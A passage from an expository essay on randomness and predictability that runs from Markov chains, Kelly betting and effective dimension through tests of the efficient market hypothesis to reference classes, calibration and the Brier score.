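A pack ends after 52 cards, but some sequences remember their past for ever. In a Markov chain, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, the probabilities for the next term depend on the current one. Take a chain of zeros and ones in which each term repeats the last with probability 0.6. Let s be the long-run share of ones. Ones follow 60% of the ones and 40% of the zeros, so

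s = 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s),

which gives s = ½. Someone who counts only ones and zeros will think he is looking at a fair coin. But a player who always bets that the last term repeats wins 60% of his bets, an edge of 20% at even money. The tosser who never turned his coin over produced a chain of this kind with 0.508 in place of 0.6.

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) studies how fast a gambler's capital can grow when a private wire brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. The wire is noisy, so each message is correct only with probability q. In the chain, the most recent term takes the place of the message, and q = 0.6.

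If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his capital each time, W wins and L losses multiply it by (1 + f)ᵂ(1 − f)ᴸ. In the long run he wins a share q of his bets, so his capital grows at a rate of

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. A slightly larger f adds to the first term in proportion to q/(1 + f) and takes away from the second in proportion to (1 − q)/(1 − f). These balance when f = 2q − 1, which makes 1 + f equal to 2q and 1 − f equal to 2(1 − q). Substituting gives

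G = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H is Claude Shannon's entropy, the average number of binary digits per result needed to record a long series of trials with probability q. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when the result is certain. For q = 0.6, H is 0.971, G is 0.029 and the best stake is a fifth of the capital. A thousand terms of the chain fit into about 971 binary digits, and the 29 digits saved correspond to 29 doublings of the gambler's money.

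The table shows what different stakes yield over 1,000 bets, of which the gambler wins 600.

| Fraction staked | Doublings per bet | Capital after 1,000 bets, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | 3.4 million |
| 20% | 0.029 | 556 million |
| 40% | −0.004 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.049 | Less than a trillionth |
| 100% | Not defined | 0 |

The number of wins varies, with a standard deviation of about 15. For the gambler who stakes a fifth, each win in place of a loss multiplies the final capital by 1.5, so with 585 wins he ends with 1.3 million instead of 556 million. He needs at least 551 wins to finish ahead, and the chance of getting fewer is below one in a thousand.

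Staking everything gives the highest average, 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰ times his money, but that average comes entirely from the one case in which he wins every bet. Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes 2q − 1 will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. This depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly noted that if the gambler's wife allowed him one dollar a week and kept whatever he won, he should bet the whole dollar each time.

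A bookmaker's cut quickly reduces the growth rate. If a winning bet on the chain pays 90 cents on the dollar, the highest growth rate falls from 0.029 to 0.016, and if it pays 67 cents or less, the gambler should not bet. On the coin-toss chain with probability 0.508, a gambler needs about 5,400 bets at even money to double the capital, and a payout of 96 cents turns the advantage into a loss.

The card player was already using Kelly's stake. With r reds and b blacks left, the chance of a red is r/(r + b), so the stake 2q − 1 becomes (r − b)/(r + b). Picking out one of the pack's 496 trillion equally likely red-black orders takes 48.8 binary digits, 3.2 fewer than recording 52 coin tosses. Those 3.2 digits correspond to 3.2 doublings of the player's money, which gives the factor of 9.08. The gain is certain with the pack because all the possible orders are equally probable, but it is not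 certain in the chain, where some sequences are more probable than others.

### How von Mises treated such sequences

The simple selection rule "bet after a one" raises the frequency of ones in the chain from ½ to 0.6, so the chain is not a collective. Von Mises said that successive observations of a changing physical system do not form a collective either, but in the summary of *Probability, Statistics and Truth* he added that his theory could still deal with them, using Markov chains among other means.

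The method is to split the sequence into collectives. Suppose a chain begins 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1. Starting with the second term, we put each term into one of two lists, depending on whether the term before it is 1 or 0.

| List | Terms | Limiting frequency of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that follow a one | 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 0.6 |
| Terms that follow a zero | 0 1 0 0 1 | 0.4 |

Each list is like the record of a biased coin. We can rebuild the chain from its first term by taking each new entry from one list or the other, depending on the previous term, and derive its other frequencies too. For example, ½ × 0.6 = 30% of consecutive pairs are two ones. *Roots of Randomness* explains that von Mises used the properties of games of chance to deduce those of other processes. In his terminology, the 0.6 is a probability, but the ½ for the whole chain is only a frequency.

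The axiom now applies to each list. The player gains by noticing the last term, and nothing in the axiom prevents this. But once he has done so, he cannot improve on 60% by betting only at prime-numbered places, or only after long runs. (For this, each list must withstand rules that look at the whole history of the chain, including the other list.) Suppose any admissible rule selects terms of which a share λ follow a one. The frequency of ones among them is

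0.6λ + 0.4(1 − λ),

which is never above 0.6 or below 0.4. So a player who bets on every term wins at most 60% of the time, and Kelly's 0.029 is the fastest his capital can grow.

This limit holds only if the two lists are collectives. Another sequence repeats its last term with probability 0.7 if that term was a repeat, and 0.45 if it was a change. Ones again make up half of it, and 60% of the terms that follow a one are ones. A player who looks only at the last term sees no difference between the two sequences. But one who looks at the last two terms can bet on a repeat after a repeat and on a change after a change. He wins 64% of his bets, and his capital doubles 74 times in 1,000 bets instead of 29. The terms that follow a one are not a collective here, and this could not have been deduced from the axiom.

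### Degrees of randomness

The chain is partly random, meaning some usable rule beats the overall frequency but none predicts every term. Finite-state dimension measures how random such a sequence is by how fast gamblers with finite memory can increase their money by betting on it. The computer scientist Jack Lutz defined a similar measure using much more powerful gamblers. He adapted a concept of dimension that the mathematician Felix Hausdorff published in 1919, the same year as von Mises' axiom.

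In *The Dimensions of Individual Strings and Sequences*, Lutz changed Ville's betting game so that the gambler's capital shrinks by a factor of 2ˢ⁻¹ at every term, apart from his winnings and losses. For s = 1 there is no shrinkage and the game is fair. For s = 0.9 he loses about 7% per term, and for s = 0 he loses half. The effective dimension of a sequence is the lowest s above which some gambler can still become as rich as he likes. Lutz allowed the same class of gamblers that defines Martin-Löf randomness. Kamke's objection rules out admitting all conceivable gamblers. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) notes that a single sequence always has dimension zero by Hausdorff's definition.

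On the chain, Kelly's gambler gains 0.029 doublings per term and pays 1 − s. He comes out ahead if s is above 0.971, so the dimension is at most 0.971. Elvira Mayordomo proved that the dimension also equals the lowest value to which the ratio

(length of the shortest program for the first n terms) / n

keeps returning as n grows. For sequences that are random with respect to a process like the chain, the Russian mathematician V'yugin showed that the highest such value is the entropy. Hoyrup (2011), in *The dimension of ergodic random sequences*, proved the same for the lowest, which V'yugin had left open. The dimension of the chain is therefore exactly 0.971. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) sums up the result as "dimension = complexity = entropy".

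Every Martin-Löf random sequence has effective dimension 1, and every computable sequence has effective dimension 0. Champernowne's sequence is computable, so its effective dimension is 0, although its finite-state dimension is 1.

A sequence can have dimension 1 and still be beatable. Van Lambalgen's casino issued a new coin each day, with a bias towards heads that faded away. Lutz proved that if the coins' biases converge to some probability p, in a way that a program can compute, the tosses have dimension H(p). For the casino's coins, this is H(½) = 1. A gambler can become rich on the inspector's record, but his capital grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of tosses, and any fixed charge per toss would ruin him.

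### Winning often and winning fast

Most people would measure a sequence's predictability by how often a good forecaster is right about it. Fortnow and Lutz (2003), in *Prediction and Dimension*, compared this measure with dimension. Their forecaster must predict every term, and both he and the gambler may use only methods that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). If α is the best achievable share of correct predictions in a sequence of zeros and ones, then

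2(1 − α) ≤ dimension ≤ H(α).

The upper bound follows from Kelly's formula, because a gambler can stake the fraction 2α − 1 of his capital on each of the forecaster's predictions. Fortnow and Lutz proved the lower bound by converting a gambling strategy into a forecaster. Suppose the strategy multiplies the gambler's capital by 2b if the next term is a one and by 2(1 − b) if it is a zero. The forecaster predicts a one with probability at least ½ + ½ log₂(2b), and a zero with probability at least ½ + ½ log₂(2(1 − b)), treating negative values as zero. This is possible because these two minimum probabilities never add up to more than 1. If the gambler's capital doubles g times per term on average, the forecaster is right at least ½ + g/2 of the time.

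A sequence with dimension 0.971, like our chain, can therefore have a best success rate anywhere between 51.5% and 60%. A best success rate of 60% is compatible with dimensions from 0.8 to 0.971. The two extremes are easy to construct.

| Sequence | Best success rate | Dimension | Doublings in 1,000 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair tosses | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Chain that repeats with probability 0.6 | 60% | 0.971 | 29 |
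| Fair tosses with a zero in every fifth place | 60% | 0.8 | 200 |
| Champernowne's sequence | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |

In the third sequence, the forecaster is always right about one term in five and right about half of the others, for an overall success rate of 60%. A gambler can skip the four uncertain terms and stake everything on the fifth. In the chain, every prediction has the same 60% chance of being right, so no bet is certain. How much a gambler can win therefore depends not only on the share of correct predictions but also on whether he knows which ones are reliable.

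The same inequality limits what a gambler can win on a sequence like Ville's. In the long run, no computable rule can correctly predict more than half the terms of a Church-random sequence with frequency ½. The sequence's dimension, measured with computable strategies, is therefore 1, so a gambler who beats it with such a strategy cannot make their capital grow exponentially.

### From "contains chance" to "cannot be beaten"

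A sequence can contain chance without being a collective, so the presence of chance does not prove that the sequence cannot be beaten. Nobody can completely predict the pack or the chain, but neither is a collective. If a sequence is a collective, then by definition no selection rule changes its frequencies, but the axiom does not determine which real sequences are collectives.

Beating a sequence also doesn't prove that it has no randomness. A player who wins 60% of his bets on the chain can write R for each repeat and C for each change. The result is a collective in which R has frequency 0.6, so his success doesn't mean that a better system would win every bet.

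Justifying the middle step requires evidence about the sequence itself. This can be knowledge of how the sequence arises, such as a casino manager has of his wheel. Otherwise the record has to be tested, and the result depends on which feature is tested. Counting ones will never distinguish the chain from a fair coin. Counting repeats shows a difference of two standard errors after about 100 terms of the chain, but only after more than 15,000 tosses for the coin tosser with a repeat probability of 0.508. Neither count would reveal that a player who looks at the last two terms can do better still.

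If a system's capital keeps doubling g times per term, the dimension is at most 1 − g, but a system's failure sets no lower limit on the dimension. Finding the shortest program that produces the record can't settle the matter either, because no general method can find that program.

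## Share prices

Economists have claimed for decades that no system can beat the stock market. They cannot justify this claim by inspecting a mechanism, as a casino manager can inspect a roulette wheel, because share prices depend on the decisions of millions of traders, many of whom are looking for a system. They argue instead that this search makes prices unpredictable, and they support the argument with tests on past prices.

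### Random walks and efficient markets

According to the random walk hypothesis, successive changes in a share's price are independent and follow the same probability distribution. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed it in 1900, and the economist Eugene Fama developed it in the 1960s. If the hypothesis is true, by Doob's theorem a trader who chooses which days to trade by looking at earlier price changes gets the same mixture of rises and falls as one who trades every day. This is von Mises' axiom applied to price changes instead of spins, and it too covers only rules that use earlier results.

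The efficient market hypothesis is about information in general. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information. He conceded that nobody could test this as it stood, so he made it more exact. Let Φ be some stated body of information, r a share's return over the next period, and E(r | Φ) the normal return, which investors expect from a share with that much risk. The excess return is

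z = r − E(r | Φ),

and in an efficient market its average, given Φ, is zero. A trader who uses only Φ therefore cannot earn more than the normal return on average, however he divides his money among shares. He may vary his stakes, as Ville's gambler does and von Mises' does not.

Fama's hypothesis has three forms, depending on what Φ contains. In the weak form it contains only past prices, in the semi-strong form everything public, and in the strong form everything known to anyone, including company insiders. Φ fixes in advance which observations a trader may use, whereas von Mises never specified this for his gambler. A trader with early news of a takeover is like a roulette player who times the ball, and he may win even in a market that is efficient in the semi-strong form.

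The normal return is usually positive, so people who buy shares and hold them expect to gain, like players in a casino that pays 11 to 10 on red. The hypothesis is only that they can't do better by choosing when to buy and sell.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea a mathematical basis in 1965 in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. He considered futures contracts, which set a price today for goods to be delivered later. Suppose a crop report is due in one month and the wheat harvest in two, and the report is equally likely to be good or bad. After a good report, wheat will sell at harvest for $4 or $6 a bushel with equal probability, and after a bad one for $6 or $12. If traders price the contract at the average of the possible outcomes, it will cost $5 after a good report, $9 after a bad one, and $7 today. The price first moves up or down by $2 and then by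 $1 or $3, and the average change is always zero. Samuelson proved that the average change is zero for any number of stages, because the average of the later averages equals today's average. Economists call such a price a martingale, since it obeys the same equation as the capital of Ville's gambler.

The wheat contract does not follow a random walk. After a rise in the first month the next move is $3, and after a fall it is $1, so a selection rule can pick out the large moves. In von Mises' terms, a long series of such contracts would not be a collective. But nobody can profit by trading on the rule, because the price is still equally likely to rise or fall. Fama therefore treated the random walk as a stronger claim than efficiency.

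Samuelson cautioned that his theorem "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well", as Delcey points out in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*. He also noted that a monopolist's sales at a fixed price may follow a random walk if many small, unrelated causes affect demand.

### Rival methods of prediction

In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, the philosopher of science John Norton uses the stock market as an example of incompatible methods of prediction that have competed for decades. He compares the four methods shown in the table.

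| Method | What the analyst studies | Founding idea | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental analysis | Companies' accounts, dividends and management | Each share has an intrinsic value, to which its price eventually moves | Nobody can measure that value reliably |
| Technical analysis | Charts of past prices and trading volumes | Traders' psychology produces recurring patterns | Traders who learn of a pattern destroy it |
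| Random walk | The distribution of past price changes | Successive changes are independent | Some investors keep winning |
| Fractal analysis | The same distribution at different time scales | Daily and yearly changes follow the same kind of distribution, with frequent extreme moves | It improves estimates of risk, not of direction |

Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician who founded fractal analysis, agreed that prices were probably not predictable in any useful way. Norton thinks that fractal analysis and the random walk have largely merged.

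Norton also distinguishes a random walk from an efficient market. An efficient market need not produce a random walk, because the efficient market hypothesis restricts only average returns, while a random walk restricts their whole distribution. A random walk does not require an efficient market either, since prices could wander just as randomly if every trader bought and sold on a whim. Past prices would then be useless to a trader, but someone who studied the companies might do well, because prices would reflect no information about them. The failure of chart-reading systems is therefore weak evidence that prices are right.

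Opponents of technical analysis have often argued that random data can produce charts resembling real ones. In 1925 the economist Frederick Macaulay reported that a plot of several thousand random results looked just like a stock chart, including the patterns analysts look for. Norton doesn't think this refutes the analysts, since people may see false patterns in random charts and true ones in real charts. He cites a computer game whose players quickly learned to tell real price charts from randomised ones when given immediate feedback. But recognising a real chart is much easier than predicting how it will continue.

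Norton thinks evidence should eventually eliminate all but one of the competing methods, because each success makes a method more credible and its rivals less so. He blames the delay on newcomers who know only one method and on veterans who are too attached to theirs. Another reason may be that a pattern can hold for fifty years and vanish once enough people trade on it, whereas Norton assumes that the same mechanisms move prices across the market.

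### Cowles and the forecasters

Alfred Cowles, an American investor turned economist, began collecting professional forecasts at the end of 1927. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles 1932, printed in 1933) analysed 45 agencies. Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* quotes its main results. Sixteen financial services made some 7,500 recommendations of individual shares between January 1928 and July 1932, and on average these did 1.43% a year worse than the average share. The shares chosen by twenty fire insurance companies did 1.20% a year worse. Twenty-four publications that forecast the whole market did 4% a year worse than the average of random forecasts.

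Cowles found that the best forecasters' records were little, if any, better than luck would produce, while the worst were possibly too bad to be luck. A reliably bad forecaster would be evidence that share prices can be predicted, because readers could profit by doing the opposite of what he advised. But with only two dozen forecasters, the evidence that any were reliably bad was weak.

Four and a half years, including the crash of 1929, is also too short a period to detect modest skill. Suppose a forecaster beats the market by an average of two percentage points a year, and his yearly lead has a standard deviation of six points. He needs 36 years to be ahead by two standard errors. Cowles did have one long record, that of Hamilton, the editor of the *Wall Street Journal*. Hamilton made 90 predictions of changes in the market over 26 years and got 45 right. Following him from 1904 to 1929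 would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% for the shares in the Dow Jones index.

In 1944 Cowles published a second study of eleven of the publications, following seven of them for 15½ years, and again found no evidence of skill. More than half of the original 24 had closed by then. Looking only at the survivors leaves out the failures and so favours the forecasters, but even the survivors could not predict the market.

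### The variance test

If a share price follows a random walk, its weekly changes are uncorrelated, and the variance of its two-week changes is twice that of its one-week changes. If a rise or fall in one week tends to continue into the next, the two-week variance is more than twice the one-week variance. The ratio of the two-week variance to twice the one-week variance is approximately 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one week's change and the next.

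Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, applied this test to 1,216 weeks of American share prices, from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index that gives every company equal weight, the ratio was 1.30 instead of 1. Small companies were the main reason, since the correlation was 42% for a portfolio of the smallest fifth of companies and 14% for the largest fifth.

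A correlation of 30% is large. If weekly returns followed a normal distribution, the week after an above-average week would also be above average about 60% of the time. Terms repeat equally often in the Markov chain on which a gambler doubled his money 29 times in 1,000 bets.

Some of the correlation could arise because small companies' shares do not trade every day, so their recorded prices respond late to news that has already moved the large ones. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that this delay would produce a weekly correlation of only 2.1% if a tenth of all shares failed to trade on an average day, and only 17% if half did.

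A trader could not easily have exploited the pattern. It did not appear in individual shares, whose average correlation was −3%, too small to be significant. It appeared only in portfolios, where the ups and downs of single companies cancel out, so a trader would have had to buy and sell many small companies' shares week after week. The pattern also faded over longer periods, and with four-week returns the test usually failed to reject the random walk. *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices* (Yilmaz, 2004) applies the same kind of test to data up to September 2003 and reports that prices move closer to a random walk as companies become larger and trading easier.

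Lo and MacKinlay stressed that they had rejected the random walk but not market efficiency, because normal returns may change from week to week. Fama had already admitted that every test of efficiency also tests some assumption about normal returns. Whenever a strategy earns more than expected, a defender of market efficiency can say that the surplus is a reward for risk. This reply is fair only if there is independent evidence that the strategy is riskier, just as the claim that a winning selection rule was never admissible needs independent evidence.

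### Trying thousands of rules on one record

In 1992 the economists Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron tested 26 trading rules on the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986, and all of them did better than holding cash. But investors had long been trying thousands of such rules on the same prices, remembering the successful ones and forgetting the rest. Kolmogorov had to limit the number of rules in his theorem on finite tables for a related reason, since with enough rules, some rule will fit any record.

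Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, tried to include the forgotten rules by applying 7,846 rules to daily prices from 1897 to 1996. If the rules were useless and unrelated, about 392 would pass a test that a useless rule passes one time in twenty. The luckiest would be about 3.8 standard errors above zero. If yearly returns had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, that rule would appear to gain about 20% a year over ten years, or 6.5% a year over a hundred.

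Many of the rules are close variants of one another, so these figures exaggerate the role of luck. To allow for this, White's method builds 500 artificial records by drawing stretches of days at random from the real one. In each artificial record, every rule's average return differs from its real average only by chance. The largest difference among all the rules shows how much luck can add to the best rule's return, and the researchers compare the return of the real best rule with these largest differences.

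The best rule was to bet on a rise when the index stood above its average for the last five days and on a fall when it stood below. This earned 17.2% a year, against 4.3% for buying and holding the index (neither figure includes dividends). Fewer than one in 500 artificial records produced a best rule this good by luck, so the early prices were not random with respect to these rules.

Three further results make the 17.2% much less impressive. The rule traded 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have cancelled the gain. It also had to trade at the same closing price that triggered the trade. Sullivan and colleagues tested a trader who always follows the rule with the best record so far, which requires no foresight. This trader earned 14.9% a year by trading immediately, but 4.6% by trading the next day. The five-day rule earned 2.8% a year from 1987 to 1996, which is not significantly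 better than zero.

The last ten years also show why the number of rules matters. The best of Brock and colleagues' 26 rules earned about 8.5% a year in that period. A single rule would do this well by luck about 5% of the time, but the best of 26 would do so about 15% of the time.

Bajgrowicz and Scaillet (2012), in *Technical trading revisited*, extended the record to July 2011. They used a more tolerant method that selects a group of promising rules and accepts that a certain proportion are merely lucky. Each month they chose rules by the previous month's results and followed them for a month. They concluded that an investor could never have picked the winning rules in advance, and that even low trading costs cancelled the gains of rules chosen with hindsight. They noted that they had tested simple rules on large companies, and that the growth of high-frequency trading suggests that profitable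 strategies exist elsewhere.

### What a small edge is worth

Modern tests look for weaker patterns among many more variables. Mirova's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, an asset manager's summary, covers a study in which Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu predicted monthly share returns from more than 900 variables. They measured success on data that the models had not seen, using

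R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared returns).

R² is 0% for always predicting a return of zero, and 100% for perfect predictions. A simple linear model with all the variables scored below zero because it had fitted the noise in its training data. Linear models that limit the influence of the variables reached about 0.26%, and decision trees and neural networks reached 0.33% to 0.40%.

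An R² of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.063 between prediction and outcome. If returns were normally distributed, the prediction would get the direction right about 52% of the time. Yet Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported large gains from such predictions, measured by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation. Using neural network forecasts to move in and out of the American market raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.77. Buying the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and betting against the tenth with the worst gave a ratio of 1.35. These ratios do not include trading costs.

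A gambler who is right 51% of the time at even odds should stake 2% of his capital, according to Kelly's formula. He expects 5,100 wins and 4,900 losses in 10,000 bets, which multiply his capital by

1.02⁵¹⁰⁰ × 0.98⁴⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4.

The standard deviation of the number of wins is 50 and he breaks even at 5,050 wins, so he has about a 16% chance of losing money after 10,000 bets.

Costs are more dangerous to him than bad luck. If each bet costs 1% of the stake and he keeps staking 2% of his capital, he gains nothing in the long run. His best option is then to halve his stake, which multiplies his capital by 1.65, compared with 7.4 without costs. If each bet costs 2% of the stake, he has no edge.

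A far smaller cost is enough to ruin a gambler who trades shares. Suppose a share moves up or down by 1% a day and a trader predicts the direction correctly 51% of the time. His average gain is 0.02% of the money invested, or two cents per hundred dollars. He profits if trading costs him one cent per hundred dollars and loses money if it costs him five.

Language models can also turn news and company reports into predictions, but testing them on past prices is difficult. A model trained on text written after the test period may have learned which companies did well. Such a model would be closer to Kamke's list of winning places than to a selection rule. A fair test uses only price changes after the model's training data end, and it deducts trading costs.

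*How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) argues, without testing returns, that a trader with more information and a more powerful model can easily find profitable strategies in a market of poorly equipped traders, but that his own trades change the prices he is trying to predict. On this view, cheap and powerful AI would help whoever uses it first and make prices harder to predict for everyone else.

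### Why somebody has to win

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that a market cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If share prices already reflected everything analysts could discover about a company, analysts would earn nothing extra from their research and would stop paying for it. But prices reflect that information only because analysts trade on it, so the market would not stay efficient.

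The argument allows for prices that reflect most of the information but not all. Some people trade for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects, for example because they need cash, and their trades make prices less informative. Analysts can then earn enough to pay for their research, and the rest of the market loses a little to them. This is consistent with a fund that beats the market by 1% a year but spends 1% of its money on research, so its customers gain nothing over the market. A roulette wheel, by contrast, stays random whether or not anyone studies it.

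The efficient market hypothesis also does not account for differences between traders. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, proposed calling a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as memory or computing time, if no strategy limited to those resources makes a profit. They studied traders who remember only the last m price changes. In their simplest example, the changes endlessly repeat the pattern −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two changes and has just seen −1 and 1 should bet on a fall, which is right in two cases out of three, while a trader who remembers the whole pattern never loses.

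For every m, they proved that some market is efficient for traders who remember m changes but not for those who remember one more. For m = 2, let three price changes be fair coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and let the fourth be the product of the three. Each later group of four follows the same pattern with new tosses. Someone who sees only the last two changes learns nothing about the next. Someone who remembers three can always bet on their product. He wins every fourth bet and, on average, half of the others, which is 62.5% overall. This is randomness relative to a class of betting rules, applied to traders instead of gamblers.

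In the model of Hasanhodzic and colleagues, trades move prices. When a trader predicts the direction of a price change correctly, his trade pushes the change towards zero, so the opportunity shrinks. When he is wrong, his trade makes the change larger, and some patterns then grow into bubbles. They proved that a trader with a long memory can sometimes earn more after a trader with a short memory has traded than in the original market. More complicated systems can thus profit from the mistakes of simpler ones. The model is highly simplified, since the traders act one after another and pay no costs.

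*Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) argues that the obstacle is the search for strategies, because finding the best one becomes exponentially harder as traders use longer price histories. There are 6,561 rules that tell a trader to buy, sell or stay out according to which of the last three days the price rose, and about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ that use the last five days. P = NP is the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and most computer scientists expect that it is false.

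*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) objects that recognising good moments to trade is only part of the problem. The trader also needs to know whether the market will get from its present state to a given later one. The paper proves that deciding this is PSPACE-complete in general, and so at least as hard as any of the problems the 2010 paper's title refers to. Results of this kind concern the worst case, so they do not show that the patterns in actual prices are hard to find.

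For simple patterns, lack of data is a more immediate obstacle than lack of computing power. A computer can find the best five-day rule without searching through all of them, by recording what usually followed each of the 32 possible histories. But that rule may only fit the noise. A trader needs about 10,000 examples of a history before a 51% tendency stands out by two standard errors, and the century of Dow Jones prices has only about 27,000 days, enough for two or three histories.

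### Skill or luck

Most people who seem to beat the market have probably been lucky. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return. If some do better, others must do worse, and after costs the average active investor falls behind the market. With so many investors competing, some will also beat the market for years by chance. If 10,000 fund managers had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about ten would beat it ten years in a row. Those ten would get press coverage, and their explanations of their success would sound convincing.

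Experience fits this account. Cowles could not tell his best forecasters from lucky ones, and the trading rule that did best over ninety years failed over the next ten. Competition among traders is also a reason to expect such rules to fail. Burton Malkiel, a leading advocate of the random walk, argued that if traders learn that prices will be higher after New Year's Day, they will buy before Christmas, and the pattern will disappear.

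The investor Warren Buffett answered this case in 1984 by listing nine investment funds that had beaten the market by wide margins, one of them since 1956. They held different shares, but all followed the method of Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, who taught Buffett at Columbia University, and looked for companies priced below their value. Buffett said he had not chosen the nine for their results, because he had known the managers and considered them superior many years earlier, in most cases more than fifteen.

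This is the right kind of answer, since choosing the candidates before the results come in removes the advantage of hindsight. It is also hard to check, because Buffett published his list only after the results were known, and by 1969, fifteen years earlier, some of the funds already had good records. A shared method makes the success harder to dismiss as nine separate pieces of luck, but it also means that one long period favourable to cheap shares could have lifted all nine.

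Norton treats the dispute as open to evidence. In principle, anyone can settle it by naming the winners in advance and waiting, but if skill adds two percentage points a year, the test takes about as long as a career.

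## Weather forecasts and life tables

Life insurers forecast more reliably than fund managers, but their forecasts apply to groups, not individuals. Von Mises counted insurance among the clearest uses of probability, and often used the death rate of men aged 40 as an example. Suppose that 9 in every 1,000 such men die within the year. An insurer lists its policyholders in the order in which they signed up, and writes 1 for each man who dies and 0 for each who survives. The list may well behave like a collective, in which case the death rate would still be 0.9% if the insurer had accepted only every second man, or only men listed directly after one who died.

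Now suppose that a quarter of the men smoke, and that 1.8% of the smokers die, compared with 0.6% of the others. The death rate among smokers is then double the overall rate of 0.9%. This does not contradict the axiom, because smoking is outside information, like the speed of a roulette ball, but the information is still worth money. If the insurer charges everyone £9 for a policy that pays £1,000, a smoker has an edge of 18/9 − 1 = +100% and a non-smoker one of 6/9 − 1 = −33%. If the non-smokers leave for a company that charges them £6, the first insurer must charge the smokers who remain £18 to break even.

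Von Mises concluded that 0.9% is a property of the class of insured men and 1.8% a property of the class of smokers, and that no single man has a probability of dying. Broad discussed this in his 1937 review, using the example of a Mr Smith who had just turned 40. Mr Smith is an Englishman, a European and a human being, and these classes have different survival rates. Choosing the narrowest class does not help. He may also be a Yorkshireman, an Etonian and a Plymouth Brother, and adding such details soon makes him the only known member of his class, where a limiting frequency makes no sense.

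Broad replied that von Mises did not need this argument, because his definition of probability already rules out single cases. The argument also does not refute people who assign probabilities to single events. It shows only that they should state the information they are relying on. They can still say that Mr Smith's probability of surviving the year, given only that he is an Englishman of 40, is measured by the share of such Englishmen who have survived it.

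Broad also doubted that life tables fit von Mises' theory at all. A gambler can throw the same die again and again, but each man dies only once, and it is hard to imagine an endless series of Englishmen who turned 40 in 1937. Broad also asked how a finite record could show that no selection whatever would change the limiting frequency. He thought that if we have good reason to believe this, we must be relying on principles of probability in some sense other than von Mises'.

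### Choosing the class

Broad's suggestion leaves open which information to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. In *Roots of Randomness*, van Lambalgen gives the example of Rachel, who smokes heavily and drives sports cars. Heavy smokers and sports car drivers each have their own frequency of death at 40, and on von Mises' view we can call either frequency Rachel's probability only as a metaphor.

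The problem affects medical practice. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, pointed out that valid methods of prediction can give the same patient very different risks. Suppose one doctor asks only about smoking and another only about blood pressure. A third of the men have high blood pressure, and 1.5% of them die, compared with 0.6% of the rest. Both doctors are right about every group they distinguish, and both get an overall risk of 0.9%. But a smoker with normal blood pressure has a risk of 1.8% according to the first doctor and 0.6% according to the second.

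A doctor who asks both questions will get a third figure, and each further question leaves fewer men in each class. Twenty yes-or-no questions make 1,048,576 classes, so an insurer with 100,000 customers would have no one in more than nine-tenths of them. Stern also argued that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. If 0.9% of the men die, the death records look the same whether each man had a risk of 0.9% or nine in a thousand were certain to die and the others were safe.

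The British statistician Dawid (2014) collected similar statements in *On Individual Risk*. A software program put one person's likelihood of committing a violent act within several months at 26%, and Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid concluded that no way of getting from group frequencies to an individual's risk is entirely satisfactory. He therefore also tried starting with a probability for each individual and asking what this implies for the frequencies in groups. Weather forecasting works this way, since each day gets its own probability of rain.

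### Calibration and skill

Forecasters cannot look up the frequency of rain on days exactly like tomorrow, because there are none. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) mentions that forecasters in the 1960s learned to sort similar weather situations into categories by how likely rain was, and then choose a probability for each category. The usual test of such forecasts is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p he uses, it rains on a share p of the days for which he forecasts p.

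Calibration does not require any skill. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster says 30% every day. He is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use his forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella. A better forecaster, who is also calibrated, says 70% on a third of the days, and it rains on 70% of them. He says 10% on the remaining days, and it rains on 10% of them.

To tell them apart, we can use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, so a lower score is better. The two forecasters score

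always 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

70% or 10%: ⅓ × (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) + ⅔ × (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.13.

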